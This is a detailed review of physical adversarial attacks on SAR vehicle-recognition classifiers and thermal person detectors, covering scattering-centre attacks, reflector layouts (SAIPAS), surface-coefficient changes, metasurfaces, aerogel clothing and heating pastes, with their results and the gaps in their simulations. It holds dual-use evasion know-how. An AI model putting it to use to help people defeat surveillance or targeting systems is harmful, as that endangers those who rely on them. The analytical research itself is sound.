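Peng and colleagues cite an earlier attack through this model, a 2021 study by Dang and colleagues that fooled an older kind of classifier on 42 per cent of images in a two-class task. Peng and colleagues' attack, SMGAA, works on modern networks. For each image it starts with 100 random guesses, each containing one, two or three scattering centres placed somewhere on the vehicle or in its shadow. It renders each guess, adds it to the radar chip and finds which way to move the parameters to raise the classifier's loss. The size of each step is partly random. If a step fails to raise the loss, the attack still keeps it half the time, which helps the search get out of dead ends. The search ends after 90 rounds, or earlier if a guess pushes the classifier's confidence in the right answer below 10 per cent.

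Peng and colleagues tested SMGAA on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight of their networks classified correctly. One scattering centre fooled the networks on 53.7 per cent of the images on average, two on 77.1 per cent and three on 87.2 per cent. With one centre, the rate ranged from 39.5 per cent for MobileNetV2 to 67.3 per cent for AlexNet.

These marks also keep much of their effect after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter cut the fooling rate of one scattering centre from 53.7 to 40.1 per cent, while PGD fell from 42.4 to 3.1 and a version of PGD that changes only a few pixels fell from 65.6 to 0.2. One pixel attack did even better than the scattering centre. This was the same team's speckle-variant attack, which smooths its changes into soft patches on the target and still had a fooling rate of 69.2 per cent after the filter.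 Attacks seem to survive the filter when they spread the change over neighbouring pixels, as real echoes and some physically impossible patterns both do.

In a smaller test on 100 images, line-shaped centres fooled the networks on 57.5 per cent of images and point-shaped ones on about 22 per cent. Lines alter more pixels, but they go dark after a slight turn. Peng and colleagues let their direction vary by only about 1.5 degrees either side of the radar's line of sight, so the attack assumes that whoever places the object knows where the radar will be.

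The centres' starting position also affected the fooling rate, which was 45.6 per cent for those that started on the vehicle or in its shadow and 20.9 per cent for those that started on the open ground. A map of the most sensitive places showed mainly the shadowed areas and the sides of the vehicle.

This result drew the most damaging objection to SMGAA. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, pointed out that a reflector in the radar shadow receives almost no signal and so returns almost none. SMGAA can put a bright point there only because it edits the finished image. The shadow also moves as the radar moves, and a reflector on the ground stays behind when the vehicle drives off.

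Ye and colleagues, who work at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the study, kept the formula and added a rule that every scattering centre must sit on the vehicle. They wrote the rule as a score *S* and looked for the parameters that maximise

$$L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(x_i,y_i)$$

where *N* is the number of centres, *L* is again the classifier's loss and λ sets how strongly the rule counts. The score has the same value everywhere on the vehicle and drops steeply outside it. While a centre is on the vehicle, only the classifier's loss steers it. If it strays, the score pulls it back. They tested this on-target scatterer attack on nine classifiers, eight of them convolutional networks and one a graph neural network, with 100 MSTAR images and up to three centres.

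Ye and colleagues report significantly higher success rates than SMGAA under the same rule, but show the rates only in a bar chart. The comparison favours the new method. SMGAA has no rule about position, so they deleted any of its centres that had landed off the vehicle before scoring the rest. The result shows that SMGAA relied on places where a reflector would not work, but not how well it would have done if its search had stayed on the vehicle from the start.

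A reflector on the vehicle can be masked by bright points already there. Peng and colleagues cap pixel values at the top of the image's range, and found that the cap removes most of a new point when it lands on a strong echo.

Both attacks also share a weakness in how they add the new echo. Peng and colleagues treat adding images as equivalent to adding radar signals, which holds only while the images still have their phase. But their attack, as written, adds the brightness of the scattering centre to the brightness of the recorded chip. Neither brightness includes phase, so the two echoes can never cancel. The error is small where the new echo is much stronger than the one already there, and large where the two are similar. Neither attack models pulses that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle. Both work in two dimensions for one viewing direction, though Ye and colleagues name a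 three-dimensional model as future work. Ruan and colleagues accordingly class both attacks as "pseudo-physical".

### Changing the surface of the vehicle

Other studies keep the vehicle's shape and change how its surface reflects. They need a simulator that starts from a three-dimensional model, and most use RaySAR, an open-source program by Stefan Auer and colleagues. RaySAR represents the radar beam as parallel rays, traces them as they bounce between surfaces, and uses the length of each path to place its echo in the image. The vehicle is a mesh of many thousands of small triangles. Each has a coefficient for mirror-like reflection, another for diffuse scattering in all directions, and settings for roughness and brightness.

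In SAR-AE-SFP, Cui and colleagues alter the first two coefficients. Each altered value is a blend of the vehicle's own coefficient and that of the surrounding ground, so the attack can only make parts of the vehicle reflect more like the ground. The search sets the blend for each triangle. RaySAR provides no gradient, so the attack estimates one by slightly changing a twentieth of the triangles, simulating the images again and measuring the change in the classifier's loss. It optimises one surface for 36 views, spaced 10 degrees apart around the vehicle.

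The results differ sharply between vehicles. Against the network ResNet50, which classified every unaltered view correctly, accuracy fell to zero for the BRDM-2 scout car, 2.78 per cent (one view in 36) for the 2S1 howitzer, 13.89 per cent for the ZIL-131 truck and 16.67 per cent for the T-72 tank. It fell only to 80.56 per cent for the ZSU-23-4 and did not fall for the BTR-60. Cui and colleagues suspect that the BTR-60's outline is too distinctive to mistake, but Ruan and colleagues report that SAR-SPA, a later attack from an overlapping team, fooled the same type of network on 83.89 per cent of BTR-60 images. Random changes to the surface coefficients left accuracy at 88.89 per cent or higher for all six vehicles, so the drops in accuracy come from the search and not simply from a duller surface.

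Cui and colleagues then simulated the altered T-72 at every degree of azimuth. Averaged over ten networks, the attack succeeded on 84.17 per cent of views in the best 60-degree sector and 48.00 per cent in the worst. They attribute the whole effect to the networks' reliance on the contrast between vehicle and ground, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that MSTAR classifiers can use that contrast to tell classes apart. The frontal armour contributed most to the attack on the T-72, probably because it takes up much of the visible surface.

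The gap between this work and field use involves the classifier as well as the vehicle. Cui and colleagues trained and tested their networks only on RaySAR images, randomly splitting views one degree apart into training and test sets. The perfect score before the attack therefore shows little about how the networks would handle a real radar image. The surface coefficients are numbers in a reflection model taken from optics, and nobody has matched them to materials.

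*SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives an altered surface in two stages. The first stage starts from the list of echo points that RaySAR produces before it draws the image. It changes the strength of these points by gradient steps until the classifier errs, using a penalty to keep the changes small and a threshold to discard the smallest ones. The second stage finds the triangle each altered point came from and searches for a diffuse scattering coefficient between 0 and 1 that would give the triangle that echo strength.

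Luo and colleagues added three simulated vehicles, a car, a jeep and a van, to ten classes of real MSTAR images and attacked six networks. After the first stage, the attack fooled the networks on an average of 99.02 per cent of car images, 77.14 per cent of jeep images and 92.58 per cent of van images. Once the changes had to come from the vehicle's surface, the rates fell to 97.87, 67.02 and 76.60 per cent. The rate for van images against VGG-16 fell from 95.52 to 26.39 per cent. The losses occur because a large triangle covers several echo points but can have only one coefficient, so the changes that the classifier is sensitive to are averaged away or lost.

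The abstract describes the 97.87 per cent as a result "in the physical world", which here means in the RaySAR simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest using radar-absorbing materials where a triangle should return less and reflectors where it should return more, but they built neither. The size of the triangles would also be a problem. If the outer surface of their car measures about 25 square metres, its 207,830 triangles cover a little over one square centimetre each on average, which makes them smaller across than the 3-centimetre wavelength. Neighbouring patches that small do not reflect independently, although the ray tracer treats them as if they did.

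The study also reports that fooling rates hardly change across a range of viewing angles, but the method generates a new surface for each angle. A vehicle has only one surface, and Luo and colleagues leave a pattern that works from several views to future work. SAR-AE-SFP goes further by using a single surface for all 36 views.

In a smaller experiment, Ruan and colleagues simulated a corner reflector beside a T-72, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 100 per cent to 87.8. Varying the reflector's mirror-like coefficient lowered accuracy to 84.4 per cent, but varying its diffuse coefficient lowered it to 27.8 and varying its roughness to 14.4, with the network mostly misclassifying the T-72 as a BMP-2. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also reports 14.4 per cent for its full method, which first locates the part of the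 vehicle that the classifier relies on and then tunes the scatterer's shape and surface. In these results, an ordinary metal reflector had little effect, and most of the drop in accuracy came from surface properties that someone would still have to manufacture.

### What could carry the change

The corner reflector is the usual choice, as Lemeire and colleagues note. It needs no power, and its physics is well known. For three square plates with edge *a*, the largest radar cross-section (the area that expresses how strong an echo is) is

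$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi a^{4}}{\lambda^{2}}$$

where λ is the wavelength. At 9.6 gigahertz, the frequency that Peng and colleagues use to model MSTAR, λ is 3.12 centimetres. A reflector with an edge of 0.3 metres then has a cross-section of

$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi\,(0.3)^4}{(0.0312)^2}\approx 313\ \text{m}^2$$

A metal sphere would have to be 20 metres across to return as much.

Suppose the surrounding grass returns a cross-section of 0.1 square metres for each square metre of ground, a plausible round figure for X-band. A patch 0.3 metres on a side then returns 0.009 square metres, so the reflector is about 35,000 times as strong, or 45 decibels stronger. The processing settings that Peng and colleagues use keep side lobes about 35 decibels below the peak. The reflector's side lobes would therefore be 10 decibels above the grass, and the image would show a bright cross centred on the reflector.

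Shrinking the reflector weakens its echo quickly, because the cross-section depends on the fourth power of the edge. Halving the edge to 0.15 metres divides the echo by 16, to about 20 square metres. The same power law makes the strength hard to control, since an edge 10 per cent too long makes the echo 46 per cent, or 1.7 decibels, stronger. When Peng and colleagues let the added point exceed the vehicle's brightest echo by a similar amount, 1.5 decibels, the fooling rate of a single centre rose from 45.6 to 79.3 per cent. They attribute the jump to software usually scaling a SAR image to its brightest pixel, so that a stronger point makes everything else darker, including the vehicle. Such an attack is closer to dazzling the classifier than to making a subtle change, although Peng and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary jamming.

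A reflector could also be made small enough that it doesn't dominate the image, but its plates would then be only a few wavelengths wide. At that size, the formula is less accurate, and the echo depends more on small details of construction and on nearby objects. The formula also gives only the peak echo, for a radar looking straight into the corner. Software can look for an added bright point even where no analyst would notice it.

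Absorbing coverings can weaken an existing point without leaving a bright mark, but they cannot add a point. A covering that absorbs 90 per cent of the power still leaves about 32 per cent of the amplitude, which is the quantity that adds up in a pixel. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated attack by Ma and colleagues that puts an absorbing covering on only part of the target. Designers have also proposed reflective coverings, such as "SAR stickers", but Lemeire and colleagues describe the physical properties of these materials as uncertain.

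Electronically switched surfaces, thin panels whose reflection a circuit can change, can do more than either. A panel that adds its own phase changes during the radar's pass disturbs the phase pattern the processor uses to place an echo, so part of the echo is smeared or misplaced. In principle, a designer can use this to shape the mark in the image without adding a large reflector, and two published attacks, SAR-PeGA and MIGAA, simulate versions of it. The panel transmits nothing of its own, but it needs power and control circuits, and some designs react to the pulses they receive. Lemeire and colleagues consider the technology still immature and found no validated flight test of any of these carriers.

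## Has an attack on radar recognition worked outside a simulator?

No published test has shown an attack on radar recognition working outside a simulator. Lemeire and colleagues in Adelaide reviewed the field for *SAIPAS*, first posted in November 2025, and found that nobody had demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition end to end with a real radar flight. Such a demonstration would require flying a radar past a real vehicle with the reflectors or altered surfaces in place, and a trained recogniser misclassifying the resulting image. No later paper in English or Chinese appears to report such a test. Armed forces may have run trials without publishing them.

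Some titles and abstracts suggest more physical testing than the papers report. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, claim "strong potential for physical realization" because their attack on a detector resembles electronic jamming, but they report no field test. The Chinese paper *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* presents an attack called SAR-AMAE and links changes in the image to changes in the radar echo, but it tests the link only by simulating the echo. Cui and colleagues put "Real Physics domain" in the title of their study of altered vehicle surfaces, though its echoes come from the RaySAR simulator.

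Ruan and colleagues call an attack physical if it changes how the target reflects or adds something to the returning signal. A designer can simulate either without building anything, so an attack they call physical may not have been tested outside a simulator.

Physical attacks have been tested on a detector for ordinary aerial photographs, but no equivalent has been published for SAR. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, researchers made patches, placed them on or near real cars, and significantly reduced the detector's performance on overhead images.

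### Four reflectors and an unknown viewing angle

Unlike most earlier simulated attacks, SAIPAS does not assume that the attacker knows where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues still assume the attacker has the classifier's weights and the radar's technical settings. The attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong label, and may put reflectors on the vehicle or on the ground around it.

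The standard version uses four corner reflectors with edges of 0.3 metres. Since each returns a strong echo over about a quarter of the compass, the four face directions 90 degrees apart, so that one is always in view. That leaves 13 numbers to choose: two position coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, and the compass direction of the first. Calling these numbers Θ, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\Big(f\big(O(S,\theta_n,\phi_n)+O(\tilde S(\Theta),\theta_n,\phi_n)\big),\,l\Big)$$

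*O* is the whole imaging process, *S* the original scene and *S̃* the reflectors. The angles θ and φ are the incidence and azimuth of view *n*, *L* is the classifier's loss and *l* is the correct label. The method is again expectation over transformation, with viewing directions in place of camera tilts.

The first image in the sum is a real MSTAR chip. The second is a simulated image of the reflectors alone. The simulation follows each pulse along fifteen paths inside a reflector (three with one bounce, six with two and six with three), then passes the combined echo through a model of the receiver and a standard focusing algorithm to form the image.

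Adding the two images requires knowing where the vehicle is in each one, because the MSTAR vehicles are slightly off-centre. Lemeire and colleagues rotated all the images of one vehicle to a common heading, averaged them and drew a rectangle around the bright area. They then fitted a rectangle of that size to each image, choosing the settings by eye because MSTAR has no marked outlines to check the fit against.

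A genetic algorithm searches for the layout by scoring 40 candidates, mixing and mutating the better ones, and repeating this for 60 rounds. Lemeire and colleagues tuned one layout per vehicle on images about 10 degrees apart in azimuth and tested it on the remaining images. The result depends heavily on the search method. With the same number of trials, Bayesian optimisation reached 35.0 per cent, two other evolutionary methods reached about 48 per cent, and the genetic algorithm reached 63.6 per cent. Further tuning raised the genetic algorithm's result to 69.1 per cent.

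The reflector's brightness in the simulation is close to a guess, because MSTAR images record brightness on an arbitrary scale and so don't show how bright a 0.3-metre reflector would look beside the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues assumed that a reflector seen head-on would peak at half the brightness of a vehicle's brightest pixel, averaged over the ten classes at their brightest angles. If the reflector has the 313-square-metre radar cross-section given by the formula in the previous section, the vehicle's brightest point would need a cross-section of more than 600 square metres. A large flat side facing the radar might reach that, but only from a few directions. A real reflector may therefore be brighter, relative to the vehicle, than the simulated one. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that even a small difference in brightness can matter a great deal.

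### What the simulated reflectors achieved

These are the average fooling rates over the ten MSTAR vehicles against A-ConvNet, which was 99.6 per cent accurate without the attack:

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, random layout | nothing | 7.4% |
| 3 | nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | nothing | 69.1% |
| 8 | nothing | 82.2% |
| 1 | within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
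| 1 | exactly | up to 99.2% |

The random layouts also had four reflectors facing directions 90 degrees apart. Their 7.4 per cent result shows that extra bright points alone are not enough to confuse this classifier, and that the search found something specific. The control is weaker than it looks, because random positions can fall anywhere in the scene, which is much larger than the vehicle, so most would land on open ground. Peng and colleagues had already found that scattering centres starting on open ground fool classifiers less than half as often as those starting on the vehicle or in its shadow. Random layouts confined to the vehicle would have shown how much of the gap comes from the reflectors being near it.

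With three reflectors, none is in view from a quarter of all directions. If the three had worked as well in the directions they covered as the four did, the rate would have been about 52 per cent, so the lost coverage explains only part of the drop to 40.7 per cent. With eight reflectors, at least two are in view from every direction, but eight are harder to install and easier to notice.

Letting the search choose every reflector's direction freely lowered the rate from 69.1 to 47.3 per cent. More freedom can't make the best layout worse, since the evenly spaced layouts are still available. The drop means the search got stuck on a worse layout, as Lemeire and colleagues suggest, and a better search might beat 69.1 per cent even with the spacing rule in place.

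"Unknown angle" here mostly means unknown azimuth. Lemeire and colleagues also aim to fool the classifier from every incidence angle, but for seven of the ten vehicles MSTAR has images at only 73 and 75 degrees of incidence. They also tested on some of the classifier's training images because they needed dense coverage of azimuth.

They also tested the layouts on networks they had not tuned them on. Layouts tuned on A-ConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9 per cent of images, compared with 69.1 per cent on A-ConvNet itself. Layouts tuned on the other networks worked less well on networks they had not been tuned on, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool whichever network the layouts came from. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, so the attacker in this test lacked the target's weights but had its training images.

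### What knowing the angle is worth

The one-reflector tests are the most relevant to earlier work. Lemeire and colleagues pointed a single reflector towards where the attacker expected the radar to be, and tuned only its position, using one image from that direction. The attack succeeded up to 99.2 per cent of the time on that same image, but 47.3 per cent of the time across all images within 45 degrees of it.

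According to Lemeire and colleagues, four earlier attacks, including SMGAA, tuned and scored their changes on a single view in the same way. Their high rates show that, for one particular picture, a search can nearly always find a change that fools the classifier. They say little about a vehicle parked in a field while a radar passes on a course the attacker can't predict. (Cui and colleagues are an exception, because they tuned one vehicle surface for 36 views.)

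An attacker who is unsure of the angle can do better than 47.3 per cent. With four reflectors, usually only one is in view, and each covers about 90 degrees, much as the single reflector does. The four did better, probably because the search had tuned them on images every 10 degrees instead of on one image, although it also ran for longer and could adjust their tilt. With images 90 degrees apart, the four reached only the 37.0 per cent mentioned earlier. Simulating more views can recover much of the effectiveness lost by not knowing the angle, provided the attacker has radar images of that vehicle from all around.

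These differences also make it pointless to rank attacks by success rate. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulate a jammer that adds a signal to the vehicle's echo in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. They report an average success rate of 90.88 per cent on six networks trained on MSTAR, and 71.31 per cent on the most resistant. The average is higher than 69.1 per cent, but the method computes a new signal for each image, and a jammer can change the echo in far more ways than four pieces of metal can. SMGAA's 87.2 per cent includes positions in the radar shadow, and SAR-PATT's 97.87 per cent depends on a new surface for every viewing angle.

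Digital attacks can be compared fairly when they all have the same limit on how much they may change each pixel. Physical attacks have no such common limit, so Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their success rates with earlier ones. An attack that ignores more of the physics will usually have a higher success rate.

### What the simulation leaves out

Lemeire and colleagues list several effects they did not model. Some would probably weaken the attack, while others could strengthen or weaken it.

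The simulation leaves out bounces between the vehicle and the reflector, because all fifteen of its paths stay inside the reflector. A real pulse could strike the hull, then a plate, and then return to the radar. The longer path delays the echo, so the image places it farther away, by half a metre (about two MSTAR pixels) for each extra metre of travel. A plate next to the hull could form a new corner with it and add a bright point that the search did not include. These bounces matter most for reflectors on the vehicle or right beside it, where an added echo also seems to affect the classifier most.

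Lemeire and colleagues criticise SMGAA for placing scattering centres in the radar shadow, but their own simulation does not include shadows either. In it, every reflector returns a signal whenever the radar is within the 90° sector it faces, even if the vehicle is in the way. The search also allows a reflector to sit on the opposite side of the hull from the direction it faces. A real reflector would hide whatever is behind it, but the simulated image keeps all the vehicle's original echoes and adds the reflector's. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the range of angles each reflector covers.

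The simulated reflector plates are perfectly smooth. At a 3-centimetre wavelength, random unevenness of about 3 millimetres would reduce a reflector's peak echo by roughly three quarters, because different parts of the plates would return the pulse out of phase. The reflectors would also get dented and muddy in use. Classifiers may be quite sensitive to such changes, since roughness lowered accuracy more than any other property in Ruan and colleagues' simulated reflector tests.

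Bright ground can make even a large reflector hard to pick out in a radar image. *SARLink* (2024), a study of sending data by satellite radar, placed reflectors with edges of about 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres on a dry lake bed, a soccer field and a grassy hill, then looked for them in images from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1. The smallest had a theoretical peak radar cross-section of about 1,700 square metres, more than five times that of the SAIPAS reflectors. Even so, rain made the ground brighter and the reflectors harder to pick out. Nearly all of them pointed straight up, which also weakened the echo because the satellite views the ground from 30 to 45 degrees off vertical.

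A fine-resolution radar would detect the reflector more easily, since each pixel would contain much less ground. The larger uncertainty for SAIPAS is how the classifier would respond to different ground, because MSTAR networks rely heavily on the background. Lemeire and colleagues tuned and tested each layout on a single patch of ground, so their results don't show whether the same layout would work if the vehicle were parked elsewhere.

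Reflectors mounted on a vehicle move with it, unlike those on the ground, but their layout is right only for the background it was computed for. Lemeire and colleagues say that someone would have to remount and realign the reflectors after the vehicle moves. Some of the computed positions might also block moving parts or sensors, because the search doesn't exclude such positions.

A vehicle that moves during the radar's pass causes a different problem. Motion towards the radar changes the phase of the echoes, and because the processing is designed for a still scene, the vehicle appears in the wrong place. At the settings in SAIPAS (a range of 5,000 metres and an aircraft speed of 50 metres per second), a vehicle approaching the radar at 1 metre per second appears shifted 100 metres along the flight path, usually with some blur. Reflectors on the ground would stay in place in the image. MSTAR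 shows only stationary vehicles, so it provides no data on moving ones for either the classifier or the attack.

**Unknown radar settings.** An attacker who doesn't know the radar's direction may not know its frequency or bandwidth either. SAIPAS took the range, frequency, bandwidth, pixel size and polarisation from MSTAR's records, and estimated the rest from similar radars. A reflector's peak radar cross-section at Sentinel-1's 5.4 gigahertz is less than a third of its value at 9.6 gigahertz, and a lower bandwidth spreads its echo over a larger area. The owner's software may also rescale or crop the image in ways the attacker hasn't seen.

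Real aircraft also stray from a straight line, and the processor has to correct for it. At this wavelength, errors of a few millimetres matter. Any uncorrected error blurs every point in a recorded image, but the added reflector is simulated with a perfect flight path, so it stays sharp. A classifier could react to that mismatch, which a real radar would not reproduce.

### Other polarisations and repeated passes

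A radar can send and receive waves that oscillate horizontally (H) or vertically (V). MSTAR, and therefore SAIPAS, uses only HH, in which both the outgoing and the recorded waves are horizontal. Radars that also record HV, the part of the echo that has switched from horizontal to vertical, could have an advantage against reflectors. In *Transpolarising Trihedral Corner Reflector Characterisation Using a GB-SAR System* (2011), researchers imaged reflectors on a university campus at 9.65 gigahertz with a radar on a nearby terrace. Ordinary three-plate reflectors returned a pure co-polar response, meaning that the wave came back in the polarisation in which it left, so they should be bright in HH and almost invisible in HV. A vehicle returns some energy in both, so a system that compared the channels might recognise the vehicle in HV or notice that the bright point is missing there. This is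 an inference, because the study did not include a recogniser. The advantage would not hold against every design, since the researchers also built a reflector that switches the polarisation.

Zhou and colleagues tested their simulated jammer on radar images of aircraft in all four polarisation channels. It fooled the network MobileNetV2 on 100 per cent of HH images, 99.5 per cent of HV and VH images, and 99 per cent of VV images. But they computed the attacks for each channel separately, so the test doesn't show whether one signal could fool all four at once.

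Repeated passes would also make the attack less likely to succeed, though none of these studies tests them. The 69.1 per cent for four reflectors is an average over viewing directions. If success in one direction were independent of success in another, three passes from well-separated directions would all give the wrong label only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the owner would get at least one correct label, and the conflicting answers might prompt someone to look at the images.

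### Surfaces that imitate other objects in a chamber

The closest thing to a physical demonstration of an attack with programmable surfaces was an experiment in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. In *Programmable Electromagnetic Space via Metasurface Clusters*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) built three panels about 14 centimetres square, each with 64 small elements. A diode switches each element between two states, which reflect a 10-gigahertz wave with a phase difference of nearly 180 degrees. The team wanted to control radio waves for purposes such as wireless communication, and to make the three panels together scatter waves as some other object would.

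A genetic algorithm chose the state of every element by trying different settings and keeping those whose predicted scattering pattern correlated best with the target object's. The predictions came from a model of how the elements influence one another, which gave the strength of the scattered wave in each direction. In the chamber, an array of eight small antennas illuminated the panels in three directions (straight ahead and 20 degrees to either side), while a receiver 7 metres away measured the scattered wave as a turntable rotated. The measured patterns closely matched those of three reference objects, one for each beam direction, apart from small errors in the direction of the peaks. Li and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to imperfect alignment and stray echoes from the control cables.

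The straight-ahead beam is the weakest evidence that the panels shaped the pattern. In simulation, the match stayed fairly good even when all the elements were in the same state, because the antennas' own beam pointed into the area where the team measured the pattern. For the two angled beams, the match fell sharply without the chosen settings, so the panels were clearly responsible for it.

This work did not attack SAR recognition, since the team formed no radar image and ran no classifier. They also controlled the transmitter, which sat on the turntable and lit the panels from known directions. An imaging radar lights the scene itself, from a direction its operator chooses, and its transmitter and receiver move together. The chamber test also matched only the relative strength of the wave at different angles, after scaling each pattern to its own maximum. To imitate a vehicle in a SAR image,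 the panels would also need to match absolute strength and phase, across the radar's whole frequency band and throughout its pass.

Size is another obstacle. The smallest detail in MSTAR images is 0.3 metres wide, and each panel is about half that width, so it would appear as one blurred point. A vehicle has many bright points spread over several metres, and imitating it would take panels over a similar area. Testing them would also take far more room, because an object's echo pattern settles into its final form only beyond a distance of about twice the square of its width divided by the wavelength. At 10 gigahertz, 7 metres is enough for objects up to about 0.3 metres wide, but a vehicle 6 metres long would need about 2.4 kilometres.

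## How can a warm or cold patch hide a person from a thermal detector?

Research on thermal attacks is more advanced than research on radar attacks. Since 2021, several research teams have built warm or cold patches and used thermal cameras to film people carrying or wearing them. In the most favourable tests, the detector missed the person in more than 90% of frames. But most of the filming took place within 10 metres of the camera, and the studies that report the number of volunteers had only a handful.

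These patches stop the detector from drawing a box around the person. Anyone watching the video would still see a human shape with dark or bright blotches on it.

### Why printed patches don't carry over

In 2019 Thys and colleagues printed a pattern on cardboard that hid the person holding it from a detector that used an ordinary camera. A thermal camera would record the cardboard as a nearly uniform grey rectangle, so an attacker has to create differences in temperature or emissivity instead. Thermal images also show little fine detail.

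Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, tried ignoring these limits. They applied the method of Thys and colleagues to grey thermal images and computed a patch pixel by pixel. When they added it digitally to images of people, it cut the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 74.57 per cent. But the patch was full of grainy grey noise that would be hard to reproduce with warm or cold objects, so they abandoned it. Later designers have mostly started from a material, worked out what marks it can make in a thermal image, and searched only among those.

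### Pushing down the detector's confidence

A detector like YOLOv3 proposes thousands of candidate boxes and gives each an objectness score, its confidence between 0 and 1 that the box contains an object. Several boxes usually cover the same person, and the person disappears only if all of them fall below the threshold, so most attacks go after the highest score. In a common notation, the attacker looks for

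$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{b}\ s_b\big(t(x_i,P_\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the list of numbers that describe the patch *P*, such as the positions of its parts. *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *N* pictures of people, *t* is a random change to the patch or the picture, and *s<sub>b</sub>* is the score of box *b*. Averaging over the pictures favours a patch that works on different people, poses and distances. Averaging over *t* is the expectation over transformation described earlier. For clothing, designers also include folds. They imitate these by shifting a few points on the pattern and bending the rest smoothly between them, much as the SRAW attack warps a radar image.

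Suppose three boxes cover a person, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and a patch changes them to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The highest score is now 0.6, so the detector misses the person at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. Published tests use both thresholds, and a given success rate is easier to achieve at 0.7.

An attacker with the model's weights can follow the gradient of this objective. For attacks without the weights, several teams have used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the detector's scores. It starts by testing a few dozen random designs. It then moves each design partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best design that any of them has found, and repeats the testing and moving.

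### Bulbs on a board

After giving up on the noisy patch, Zhu, Li and colleagues used small light bulbs. A lit bulb appears to a thermal camera as a bright spot that fades smoothly outwards, and a Gaussian curve (a bell curve) fitted the measured temperatures well. They could therefore simulate a patch as a sum of identical spots and search only for the spots' positions, which meant choosing nearly 1,000 times fewer numbers than for the pixel patch.

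In the digital test, a patch with 22 spots cut YOLOv3's average precision by 64.12 per cent. A blank patch of the same size cut it by 29.69 per cent and random noise by 25.05 per cent, so much of the effect comes from covering part of the body.

For the physical test, several people walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. The team filmed 20 videos, half indoors and half outdoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. Average precision fell by 34.48 per cent with the bulbs and by 14.91 per cent with the blank board. The bulbs' advantage over the blank board was about 20 points, down from about 34 in simulation.

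Part of that loss probably comes from viewing angle. The simulation rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees within the plane of the image, but did not turn it away from the camera as a walking person would. The filming distances may matter too. The team tuned the patch on images of people at least 120 pixels tall. With the camera that recorded those images, a person 1.75 metres tall appears that large only within about 11 metres.

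### Clothing with an insulating pattern

A board works only from the front. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), from an overlapping team, describes a garment meant to work from all sides. It uses aerogel, a light material that insulates so well that the area it covers looks dark to a thermal camera. The pattern is a 20 by 20 grid of squares, each insulated or bare, which looks like a QR code and repeats across the cloth. To find the pattern, a computer cropped random pieces of the repeating design, bent them to imitate folds, and pasted them onto images of people, so that whichever part of the garment faces the camera should have some effect.

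A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so the team gave each square a probability of being insulated, adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent, and rounded them at the end.

In simulation, the pattern cut YOLOv3's average precision by 87.7 per cent. A random pattern of squares cut it by 57.9 per cent and a uniformly dark patch by 30.1. For the physical test, five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, in each of four garments. The detection threshold was 0.7. The results, from 900 frames per garment, were as follows:

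| Garment | Fall in average precision |
|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 64.6% |
| Random pattern | 28.3% |
| Fully insulated | 22.8% |
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0% |

The fully insulated garment is the best evidence that the optimised pattern does more than hide heat. It blocks more of the body's heat than the patterned garment, yet the detector was much better at finding people wearing it. A person with a uniformly cool torso still has a person's outline, a warm head and warm legs.

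The angle test helps explain why the garment did less well on film than in simulation. At 5 metres, it worked best with the volunteer's front or back to the camera and worst side-on. Zhu, Hu and colleagues suggest that less of the pattern showed from the side. When the volunteer faced the camera, the detector missed them in more than 80 per cent of frames between 3 and 7 metres, but the miss rate fell quickly beyond 7 metres.

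Designers have since begun using three-dimensional models of the body, which let them simulate side views directly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) places square aerogel patches on the inside of clothing, using such a model to search for their positions and orientations. It reports success rates of 80.11 per cent indoors and 76.85 per cent outdoors against YOLOv9, a much newer detector. Research on visible-light attacks also moved from flat patches to whole garments because, according to *AdvDyn*, flat patches fail at steep angles and when the body moves.

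### Warming and cooling pastes

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses commercial warming and cooling pastes that a person can stick to the body and cover with a garment, whereas a bulb board or a suit covered with aerogel squares is conspicuous. Each paste appears in the thermal image as a block with no texture, so the search adjusts the blocks' size, shape and position. It builds each shape by filling or emptying the cells of a three-by-three grid.

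They attacked YOLOv5, which had an average precision of 94.8 per cent on the FLIR street images. In simulation, four blocks, each built on a square grid with sides 12 per cent of the person's height, lowered the average precision to 43.0 per cent and hid 40.4 per cent of the people the detector had found before.

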